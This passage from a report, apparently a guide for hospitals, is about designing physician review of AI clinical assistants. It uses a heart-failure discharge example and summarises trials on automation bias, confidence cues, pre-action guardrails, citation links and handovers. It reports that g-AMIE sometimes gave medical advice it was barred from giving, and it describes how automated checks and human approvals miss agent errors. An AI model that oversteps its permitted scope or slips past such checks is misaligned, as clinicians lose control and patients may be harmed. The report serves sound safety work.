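Physicians' comments also offer some support for keeping the screen simple. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 people who left comments wrote that AI advice made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment rather than a more detailed display of options. The researchers suggest that the detailed displays drew attention away from the patient. Seven comments are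 thin evidence, but designers should at least check that each addition to the screen helps.

### Marking the doubtful items

Forcing functions make the physician put as much effort into checking good items as bad ones. If software could identify the doubtful items, the physician could concentrate on those.

Qazi and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each case.

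According to the trial's registration, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models reported 100% confidence. Even green recommendations carried a standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. Because the same physicians received both the traffic light and the reminder, the trial can't separate their effects.

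Conditions on a ward would be less favourable than in the trial. Half the trial's recommendations were wrong, so physicians who heeded the light often found a real error. If only one item in a hundred is wrong on a ward, most warnings may be false, and physicians may stop looking at them. The trial's errors were also planted by researchers, and models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which probably shares some of ChatGPT-5.1's blind spots.

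In the heart-failure case, three models given the assistant's 02:00 summary would probably all give the plan high confidence scores, because the summary leaves out the cardiologist's letter. A fixed rule would work better here. Ordinary software can compare the two medicine lists and mark every drug that appears on only one of them, without estimating confidence.

### Checks that decide what people review

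Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, used software to select which diagnoses a clinician would see. Their agent uses a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It gathers the patient's history and test results and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rates whether the evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis, without seeing the submitted diagnosis or the reasoning behind it. Clinicians review only the half of cases with the lowest ratings.

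The agent misdiagnosed 88 of 551 cases of common acute conditions. The check sent 85 of those to clinicians and let three through. About 99% of the diagnoses that skipped review were correct. Among the cases sent to clinicians, about 31% of the diagnoses were wrong, compared with 16% overall, which gives reviewers a good reason to keep looking for errors.

The check worked less well on other patients, which the researchers had planned for. Before going live, the system must meet a 95% target for accepted diagnoses on local cases, with a margin for chance. On abdominal pain, where several conditions look alike, a single run came too close to the target, so the system had to compare five runs of each case. On a set covering many specialties, the small model was right only 48% of the time, so the rules sent every case to a clinician.

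For some liver cancer records that lacked important imaging findings or included unusual tumours, repeated runs produced the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement between runs did not reveal the error. The spironolactone error is similar, because the evidence the assistant collected looks sufficient and nothing in it shows that a letter is missing. The 95% target is also low for dangerous decisions, since it allows up to one in twenty of the diagnoses accepted without review to be wrong.

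Another kind of check examines each action just before the agent carries it out. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on simulated radiology paperwork for *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. Many cases included a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. The researchers counted runs in which the agent recorded at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

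| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may access and change | 19.4% |
| The same limits plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Limits, rules and a second model as checker | 13.2% |

The full set of checks prevented about a third of these runs from going wrong. In one case, a CT scan had shown an unexpected clot in the lung arteries, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had passed this on. The agent's draft listed a different finding, from the previous day's chest X-ray, as already communicated. A reader could have concluded that the clinical team knew about the CT results. A fixed rule blocked the draft because the X-ray report belonged to another examination.

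The checks missed the other two-thirds mostly because agents misjudged information they already had, which more searching wouldn't fix. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they went on to make an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it as their source. A reviewer who only confirms that a citation exists would approve those statements.

Roughly two-thirds of the actions that the checks blocked would have been harmless. In the study, blocked actions went back to the agent for revision, which takes little effort. If a hospital sent every blocked action to a physician instead, about two-thirds of the interruptions would be unnecessary. It makes sense to have the agent revise first and involve a person only if the problem remains.

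All this supports using automated checks to move an item up the physician's list. Removing an item is a much bigger step, and the evidence doesn't justify it for restarting spironolactone.

### Approving one item, a group or the whole plan

If the physician can approve the entire discharge plan with one click, spironolactone gets no more attention than transport home. But if every item needs separate approval, the physician might accept the drug on the third screen and not notice by the ninth that the plan contains no repeat blood test.

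*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an experimental Google system that needs a physician's approval before it gives a patient medical advice. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second model screens each reply and rewrites any that break this rule. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reviews both on one screen, next to the full transcript, and can edit any part of them. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

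In a test, g-AMIE interviewed actors in 60 simulated consultations. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them.

- **Keeping to the rule.** The system avoided giving individual medical advice in 90% of consultations, so in six of the 60 some advice reached the patient before a physician had approved it.
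- **Acceptance.** Reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.
- **Quality.** Independent physicians rated the combined result of the drafts, edits and final decision favourably in 68.3% of cases, well ahead of both comparison groups. Those clinicians don't normally work under such restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them.
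- **Time.** Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved the rating of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. They often shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may explain part of the drop. Independent physicians considered the final decision appropriate in only half the cases, and they usually complained about how the reviewer had edited the notes. A physician who changes a draft is clearly engaged with it, but the changes don't necessarily improve it.

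The design suits a first interview because the transcript contains all the information g-AMIE collected about the patient. A hospital chart is far too long to show beside a discharge plan in the same way.

A treatment plan is harder to divide, because its parts depend on one another. Radiotherapy departments have long dealt with this problem. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour on a scan and prescribes a dose, and a planner works out how to deliver it. Nobody can sensibly approve the beams one at a time, because the patient's dose comes from all of them together.

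An oncologist and a medical physicist each review the whole radiotherapy plan, but for different things. The oncologist judges whether the tumour will receive enough radiation and whether the dose to nearby organs is acceptable. The physicist checks the calculations and machine settings, and whether the plan matches the prescription. The physicist is more likely to catch a wrong dose per session, and the oncologist a poor compromise between treating the tumour and sparing healthy tissue. Both can miss a mistake in the original outline of the treatment area, because the calculations can be correct even when the plan treats the wrong place.

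Software can now generate much of a radiotherapy plan automatically. The physicist's check still applies, since the physics is the same whoever made the plan, but the oncologist's task changes more. A human planner who tries several arrangements learns which organ is hard to spare and can tell the oncologist. An oncologist who receives one finished plan from the software may not learn that there was a difficult choice. Showing a second plan with a different compromise would help.

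For the heart-failure discharge, a hospital could divide the work in the same way, with a pharmacist checking each drug against the newest kidney and potassium results and the physician deciding whether the overall treatment suits this patient at home. The screen should group items that depend on each other, such as spironolactone and its follow-up blood test. It should also prevent the physician from approving the drug while the test is missing. The physician can approve transport, the diet leaflet and the clinic appointment with one click, then check the whole plan for conflicts before signing it.

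### Whether there is enough time

Even a well-designed screen fails if the physician has to hurry. Suppose a physician must approve 60 actions a day, and each takes 90 seconds to review properly. That requires 90 minutes. If the schedule allows only 45, the physician can either review 30 actions properly and leave the rest, or spend 45 seconds on each of the 60.

Forcing functions also take up clinicians' limited time. A 30-second wait like the one Buçinca and colleagues tested would add half an hour if the hospital applied it to all 60 actions, but only three minutes if limited to the six most dangerous.

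Review time also determines how much time the assistant saves. If a physician needs two minutes to prepare each action by hand, 60 actions a day take two hours. The assistant then saves 75 minutes a day with 45-second reviews and 30 minutes with 90-second reviews. A business case based on saving 75 minutes depends on physicians reviewing quickly, and managers may resist anything that slows reviews down.

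More accurate drafts may not solve this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment, with each section of text shown beside a chart of the relevant data. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own work, changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problem. Yet they reported saving no time compared with writing the reports themselves, which typically takes at least 15 minutes.

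Zhang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since a physician who is accountable for every line has to check them all, however good the draft is. The evidence is limited because the three physicians rated the time saved, the researchers didn't measure it, and the ratings disagreed. The result is also partly good news for safety, because physicians who save no time may be the ones who are really checking. If review times fall sharply after a hospital introduces an assistant, the hospital should find out why.

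Poor drafts also create editing work for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers compared AI drafts with what clinicians would write and estimated how much editing each draft needed. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, and failed to ask important follow-up questions.

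In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician can shorten a wordy draft in a few seconds, but noticing a missing question requires thinking through the patient's case from the beginning, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

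The team also trained models on a mix of physicians' and AI-generated replies, which reduced the estimated editing by 26%. The study shows that drafts need editing, but the team didn't measure how much of clinicians' time this takes. A hospital can measure it during a pilot by timing the same physicians with and without drafts, including the time they spend reading drafts they then discard.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

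The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully clinicians review. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, perfect reviewers will approve 99% of what it prepares. The record's logs contain better clues, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| What the logs show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Physicians approve long plans within a few seconds | They discussed the plan on the ward round or read it earlier |
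| Approving a restarted heart drug takes no longer than approving a clinic appointment | The physician already knew the patient well |
| Most approvals happen in a burst at the end of the shift | Physicians deliberately saved up the low-risk items |
| Physicians sign without opening the newest results | The approval screen already displayed them |
| Edits change the wording but almost never a drug, dose or test | The clinical content was right |
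| Answers to a reflection question are identical for every patient | The question doesn't fit most patients |

If the number of actions doubles over six months and total review time stays the same, physicians are spending half as long on each action, on average. Unless the new actions are much simpler, review has probably become shallower. A hospital can track this by department rather than by individual, which matters because physicians who know they are being timed can leave the screen open.

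When several of these signs appear together, the hospital can let safe actions go ahead without approval or put review time into the rota. If it can do neither, the assistant should prepare fewer actions.

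## Showing evidence and reasoning that can be checked

A physician can spend the full 90 seconds on the spironolactone order and still approve it if the screen shows nothing to check it against. Designers can put reasons, links, confidence scores or test results next to an order, but the material that makes a plan most convincing doesn't always help a physician find the mistake in it.

### Data, inference, confidence and action

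A drafted plan might contain the line "Resume spironolactone, potassium normal." A physician has to check the parts of this line in different ways. The potassium result is patient data, which the physician can compare with the record if the screen shows the value and the time. The assistant has also inferred that spironolactone is still a current treatment. This inference can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right, so the physician needs to see which facts it depends on. The action is an unsigned order to resume the drug, and the physician also needs to know whether the assistant managed to book the follow-up blood test. The line is worded as if it were certain, although nobody has measured how certain it is.

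The best-known scheme for organising such a display is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. It follows Endsley's three levels of awareness:

1. To help the operator perceive what is going on, the display shows the agent's goal, its current status, its plan and the conditions it has detected.
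2. To help the operator understand the plan, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints the agent took into account.
3. To help the operator anticipate what comes next, it shows the outcome the agent predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

For a clinical assistant, level 1 covers the data and the actions, level 2 covers the inference, and level 3 covers the confidence and the expected effect on the patient. In the heart-failure case, level 3 would include the assistant's prediction of the patient's potassium level after a week at home on the drug.

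All three levels of the model describe the agent, so before a hospital can use it, the physician also needs to be shown the newest results straight from the record. Otherwise, a screen could follow the model exactly and still show a potassium of 5.0, the value the assistant used, after a higher result has arrived.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice, and an explanation might persuade them to take it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a Danish trial of software that monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. The software detected more cases than the dispatchers did, but its alerts didn't significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. The alerts came without reasons, which Hildt suggests could be part of the explanation,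 though nobody has studied why the dispatchers didn't act on more of them.

Explanations that persuade clinicians to follow advice help only when the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would also have done well. Hospitals need to know whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

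The classic test of this used image-reading models, not language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through nine written cases, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

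In a study summarized by Patient Safety Learning (2023), clinicians saw predictions from standard models and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

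The explanations shown to clinicians revealed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Seeing what a model relied on is evidently not enough if the clinician doesn't ask whether it is relevant.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's opinion in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

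| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
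| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw detailed reasoning or almost none, as the last column shows. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the step-by-step format helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The comparison is rough, though, because the model gave wrong advice on different cases in each format.

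GPT-4 was also right more often when it generated its reasoning step by step, which could account for part of the gain. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. This second analysis may understate the effect, since it drops the cases where the format could matter most.

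In this experiment, the list of five diagnoses was associated with the highest rate of following wrong advice. This is a useful warning because doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on one answer too early, and a list of alternatives seems like it would help them do that.

Other evidence points to small effects. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction. The last increase could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

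A discharge plan is harder to check than a scan, and the reason an AI assistant gives for its advice may not be the real one. A hospital therefore shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until it has tested them on cases where the advice is wrong.

### Showing the situation before the suggestion

A different approach is to show people the facts of the case before the recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this outside medicine by having people recruited online decide whether a probe should land on Mars.

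Some participants first viewed three screens about the satellites, dust storms and entry angle, and some of them also answered a question about each. Others learned nothing about these conditions. All participants then saw six charts describing a proposed landing path. Half only looked at the charts, and the other half had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". All participants then made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice.

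The experiment had two runs of 90 people each. In the first, the AI was always right. Before seeing its answer, people who had seen the conditions gave the same answer as the AI 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who hadn't. In the second run, the AI was right 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to accept its answer, though many still did.

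Marking the charts made no significant difference in either run. Results trended better with marking when the AI was unreliable, but participants tended to find marking more demanding and frustrating. Evaluating a suggestion therefore helped less than understanding the situation it was meant for.

This result may not hold on a ward, because the participants were novices and the researchers designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them. Srivastava and colleagues inferred shared awareness from whether the person and the AI agreed, which they call a crude measure. The background information also matched exactly what the AI used. A physician who saw only the data behind the 02:00 plan would see a normal potassium and an old medicine list.

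Still, the idea is easy to try. Even if a hospital doesn't ask for the physician's own decision first, the approval screen can show the newest results above the plan. The Mars participants found that the extra information took more effort to use, so this too is best kept for dangerous orders.

### Links from each claim to the chart

Many products now link each statement in a summary to the note or test result behind it. The best evidence on such a tool comes from Duke University's health system, which built one called Scout. It searches a patient's whole record and answers questions in text, with a citation for each claim. When the source is a note, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage.

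*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) compared Scout with the ordinary record. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, such as preparing a patient's details for a cancer meeting. They used Scout for five cases and the record alone for the other five, in random order. People who already knew the patients could not take part. Senior physicians scored the quality of the work without knowing whether Scout had been used.

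| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% shorter (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Workload, 0–100 | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Accuracy, 0–10 | | | +0.20 (−0.20 to +0.61) |
| Completeness, 0–10 | | | +0.84 (+0.44 to +1.24) |
| Relevance, 0–10 | | | +0.05 (−0.33 to +0.43) |

The time saving is large, and any loss of quality stayed within the half point the trial allowed. But Duke staff both built and tested the tool, at a single health system, and the paper is a preprint, released before peer review.

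The trial measured the quality of the finished work, but not how many of Scout's errors participants caught or how well they knew the patient afterwards. Their knowledge of the patient seems worth studying because participants rated their own performance worse with Scout, by 4.8 points out of 100, although the physicians scoring their work did not rate it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find information themselves become familiar with the source material, which may make them more confident. This resembles Bainbridge's point about operators who run a plant by hand, though unfamiliarity with a new tool could also explain the lower self-ratings.

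The team also checked Scout's raw answers. A second language model, GPT-4.1, broke 70 answers into separate claims and compared each claim with the chart. It flagged 51 claims as unsupported or contradicted, and found no problem in 47 of the answers. People then checked all 187 claims in the answers for five patients. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of these, but 11 of the 17 were supported, and two more were true but lacked a proper citation. That left four faulty claims, about 2% of the 187. These five answers contained a third of all the flags, so Scout's usual error rate may be lower.

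Scout's faulty claims either put symptoms in the wrong category or relied on old information that a newer document contradicted. None was a pure invention. The spironolactone error relied on old information, so a physician who clicks the link beside "resume spironolactone" will find the drug on the spring medicine list, as cited.

Links also take time to use. The five answers averaged 37 claims. If opening and reading a link takes ten seconds, checking all 37 takes more than six minutes, longer than participants spent on a whole case, so they presumably checked only some. Designers can make this selection for the reader by showing the source text and its date on the page for a few dangerous items and leaving the rest behind links.

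### Listing what the assistant did not read

A link lets the reader check a statement that is on the page. If the assistant has invented a potassium value, the link will lead nowhere or to a different number. But if the assistant omits a fact, as with the cardiologist's letter, there is no link to follow.

GPT-4.1's check of Scout also can't detect omissions, because it starts from the claims Scout made. The expert scores for completeness are more informative, and they were higher with Scout, so a good search tool may miss less than a hurried person does. But an average score can't show whether a missing item was a trivial detail or an important letter, and Gao and colleagues say that errors of omission still need proper analysis.

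A hospital can close part of this gap without relying on the model. The record lists the patient's documents, and the log shows which ones the assistant opened. Ordinary software can compare the two and display what was missed, such as "Not opened: three cardiology letters, most recent in summer."

A full list of the records an agent left unread can be long. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied an experimental agent that chose which records to read before predicting whether a patient would die. Three intensive care clinicians received all the available records for 72 patients, typically 124 per patient. The agent had typically read 54% of them, so a typical patient's list of unread records would have had nearly 60 entries.

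Most of the entries the agent left unread didn't matter. The clinicians marked 1,397 records as essential to their own predictions, and the agent had read 92.8% of them. In 196 of 216 reviews, they found that it had read every essential record. This is encouraging for an agent that read about half the chart, particularly since the researchers had picked extra cases in which its predictions were wrong. But it had missed something essential in about one review in eleven, and the clinicians could check for omissions only because they had the whole chart.

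The list has to put the important items first. For a medicine order, software can search the unread documents for the drug's name and show any match at the top. In the heart-failure case, this search would find the summer letter in a fraction of a second. The search wouldn't find a letter that another hospital never sent, so the screen should also show any outside records that the hospital knows are missing.

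### Logging the options at each step

Bao and colleagues built their agent, Decision2Care, so that people could review its decisions afterwards. Decision2Care gives a model a fixed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each one instead of generating its next step as text. Ordinary software then carries out the most probable action, and orders a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The log stores the question, the patient information available at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule that the software applied.

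One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after an operation to remove the gallbladder. Before any tests, the agent gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The correct diagnosis was a blood clot in the lungs, which the agent first put at 0.05. It raised that to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. Anyone reading the log can see the initial error and the result that corrected it.

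The log also records rejected options. For a patient with appendicitis and an antibiotic allergy, the agent's first two treatment choices failed an automatic allergy check and the third passed. A finished order shows only the third, but a physician who sees all three in the log knows that the allergy affected the choice and can judge whether the check was right.

A run takes about two seconds, so researchers can remove one piece of evidence and repeat the run. When they removed two pancreatitis blood tests for patients who had the disease, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source made no difference. Deleting spironolactone from the old medicine list would test the discharge plan in the same way.

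Bao and colleagues tested the agent on 546 past emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for a text-based agent run on three different models. It was confident in 269 of its diagnoses, and 265 of those were right. In each of the four wrong ones, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. Without that report, it diagnosed three of the four correctly.

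The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent made that diagnosis without ordering the blood tests for pancreatitis. When the researchers added one of the missing results, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence dropped below the cut-off, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

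On-screen confidence scores need careful labelling. Decision2Care's cut-off was 0.70, but 98.5% of the diagnoses above it were correct, so a reader would be wrong to take 0.70 as a 30% chance of error. Bao and colleagues tested the score only as a way to rank cases. It fell sharply when they replaced the decisive results with normal ones. The score then stayed high in only about 4% of cases, but roughly one in six of those diagnoses was wrong. An outdated normal potassium result could similarly mislead an assistant.

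A retrospective test like this can show that investigators who already know a diagnosis was wrong can find the cause. No physician used the log to approve anything, so whether one would spot the problem in it before signing remains untested. The model answered an average of 233 questions per case, far too many to read on a ward. A useful display would show only the steps where the leading option changed or an automatic check blocked a choice.

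A fixed list of options also has a drawback, because the assistant can't choose an action that isn't on it. If the only options for spironolactone are "restart" and "don't restart", someone reading the log won't see that the assistant should have found out why the drug was stopped.

### What clinicians say they want to see

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. One nurse would be glad to hand over coordination work but wanted to know "what it has done and where things have been changed", especially if it affected the patient. Another wanted to know why the system was acting and "what I can do if I disagree". A physician said that without understanding why the system acts, "I cannot trust it in clinical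 care."

Most participants described what they expected rather than what they had experienced, and all had volunteered. Their requests are a good guide to what clinicians will look for on a screen, but they don't establish which information will improve decisions. The request for reasons is the hardest to meet, because clinicians can trust a fluent explanation even when they shouldn't. The request to see what changed is easier, because a program can compare the record before and after the assistant's work and list every difference.

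Several interviewees expected that checking the assistant would become a job of its own. One physician said the technology might reduce paperwork but "increases the mental load of supervising everything." A screen showing every link, probability and log entry would meet the demand for transparency but would add to that load.

### The heart-failure plan on two screens

At 07:15 the physician opens the discharge plan. Both screens in the table below contain the same order, and neither misquotes the record.

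| | Poor display | Good display |
|---|---|---|
| Newest results | "Electrolytes within normal limits," with a link | Potassium at 07:10, marked high, beside yesterday's 5.0 and the earlier 4.4; kidney function, marked worse |
| Data the assistant used | One medicine list | Both medicine lists, with spironolactone marked as present in spring and absent on admission; potassium from yesterday morning |
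| Inference | "Resume spironolactone: guideline treatment for heart failure" | "Assumed to be a current treatment because it is on the spring list. No newer document confirms this." |
| Confidence | "High confidence" | No score; a warning that newer results have replaced the ones behind this order |
| Actions | "Medicines reconciled, follow-up arranged" | Spironolactone order prepared, not signed; repeat blood test **not booked** because the record rejected the request |
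| Not read | Nothing shown | Three cardiology letters, one of which mentions spironolactone, with that sentence displayed |

The poor display would score well on a citation check, because the link beside "electrolytes within normal limits" opens a real result and the guideline does recommend the drug. The physician would have to suspect a problem first and then search the record to find it.

On the good display, the first row gives the physician enough reason to stop the order. The row on unread documents shows why the drug disappeared from the admission list, so the physician can permanently correct the plan rather than just postponing the drug until the potassium improves. Most of this information comes from ordinary software that compares lists, dates and log entries. The assistant's account appears in only one row and is labeled as an assumption.

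The good display can still fail. If the cardiologist wrote "Aldactone", a brand name for spironolactone, a search for the generic name alone would miss the letter. If the letter never reached the hospital, the screen can show only that the drug disappeared between spring and admission and that no document explains the change. That should prompt the physician to ask the patient or phone the clinic.

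## Keeping the patient's current state in view between approvals

The good display works because the physician opens the plan at 07:15, five minutes after the potassium result arrives. At 07:05, the same screen would have shown a potassium of 5.0 and no warning. The assistant had started work five hours earlier, and nobody had needed to look at the plan since. After the physician signs, a pharmacist and a nurse will also act on the plan. The patient can get worse at any time during this process, and approval takes up only a moment of it.

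### Actions nobody expected

Airline pilots ran into this problem when cockpit computers took over much of the flying. Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They call it an automation surprise when a crew finds the aircraft doing something unexpected, or not doing something they had counted on. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

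Before the surprise, the crew believes the system is set to do one thing when it is set to do another, perhaps because it changed mode by itself. Crews generally noticed the mismatch only when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, even though displays reported the system's status. By then there was sometimes too little time to recover. In the heart-failure case, a physician who misses the restarted spironolactone in the record might first learn of it when the patient returns with a disturbed heart rhythm.

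If an assistant's action surprises a clinician, that is a warning even if the action was right. Suppose the assistant orders a repeat potassium test at 03:00, which it is allowed to do. The physician sees a technician drawing blood and asks who ordered it. The test was a good idea, but the physician either didn't know that the assistant could order tests or didn't know that the potassium was rising. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, treats such a surprise as a safety event whether or not the action was correct. This is an argument rather than a research finding, but a hospital can easily adopt it by asking staff to report "I didn't expect that" as they would a near miss.

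According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- Its users don't fully understand how it behaves in different situations.
- It gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

An overnight assistant meets the first condition by design, and probably the second, since its steps vary from patient to patient. Hospitals have most control over the feedback. Telling pilots to watch status indicators more closely generally didn't work. Woods and Sarter therefore wanted displays that show what has changed, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. Their evidence comes mostly from cockpits, though they report similar patterns among physicians using computers in critical care.

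### What I-PASS changed

Every shift change between clinicians leaves the same gap in knowledge of the patient's current state. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* singles out the start of the night shift, when one physician takes over many patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior doctors.

I-PASS is a fixed order for handing over a patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points so that the person handing over can correct them. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested it in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and counted for another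 six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two physicians who didn't know which period an incident came from classified each one.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that no error caused | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
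| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23%, and the harm they caused fell by 30%, or about one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. Spoken handovers took almost no longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4. There was hardly any change in harm that better communication couldn't have prevented, which makes it less likely that the nurses were just counting less strictly.

The last row matters most for the heart-failure case. Medication errors made up about half of all errors, and their small decline could be due to chance, even though written handovers now included a medicine list more often. So a good handover from an assistant can't replace a pharmacist's check of the spironolactone order.

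The study had no control hospitals, so other changes over those years may have contributed to the fall in errors. Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. The programme combined the fixed order with workshops, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign, so Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell which elements mattered.

Results elsewhere are less clear. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of staff who answered a survey said communication and safety had improved. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium didn't differ significantly between about 1,000 patients treated before the programme and a similar number treated after it. Most of those outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so they may be poor measures of the programme's effect. More experienced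 physicians are the people most likely to supervise an AI assistant, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says that whether I-PASS lasts among them still needs study.

### Huddles and the plan to "continue to observe"

A handover happens once per shift, but patients get worse in between. Cincinnati Children's Hospital tried to catch this with huddles, short meetings about which patients are at risk. Brady, Muething and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Situation Awareness to Reduce Unrecognized Clinical Deterioration and Serious Safety Events*, began by reviewing 20 serious safety events and 80 transfers to intensive care. Every case had at least one of five warning signs:

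- a worried family
- a high-risk treatment, or one the ward didn't normally give
- a high early warning score, calculated from the child's vital signs and other observations
- a clinician's gut feeling that the child was close to the edge
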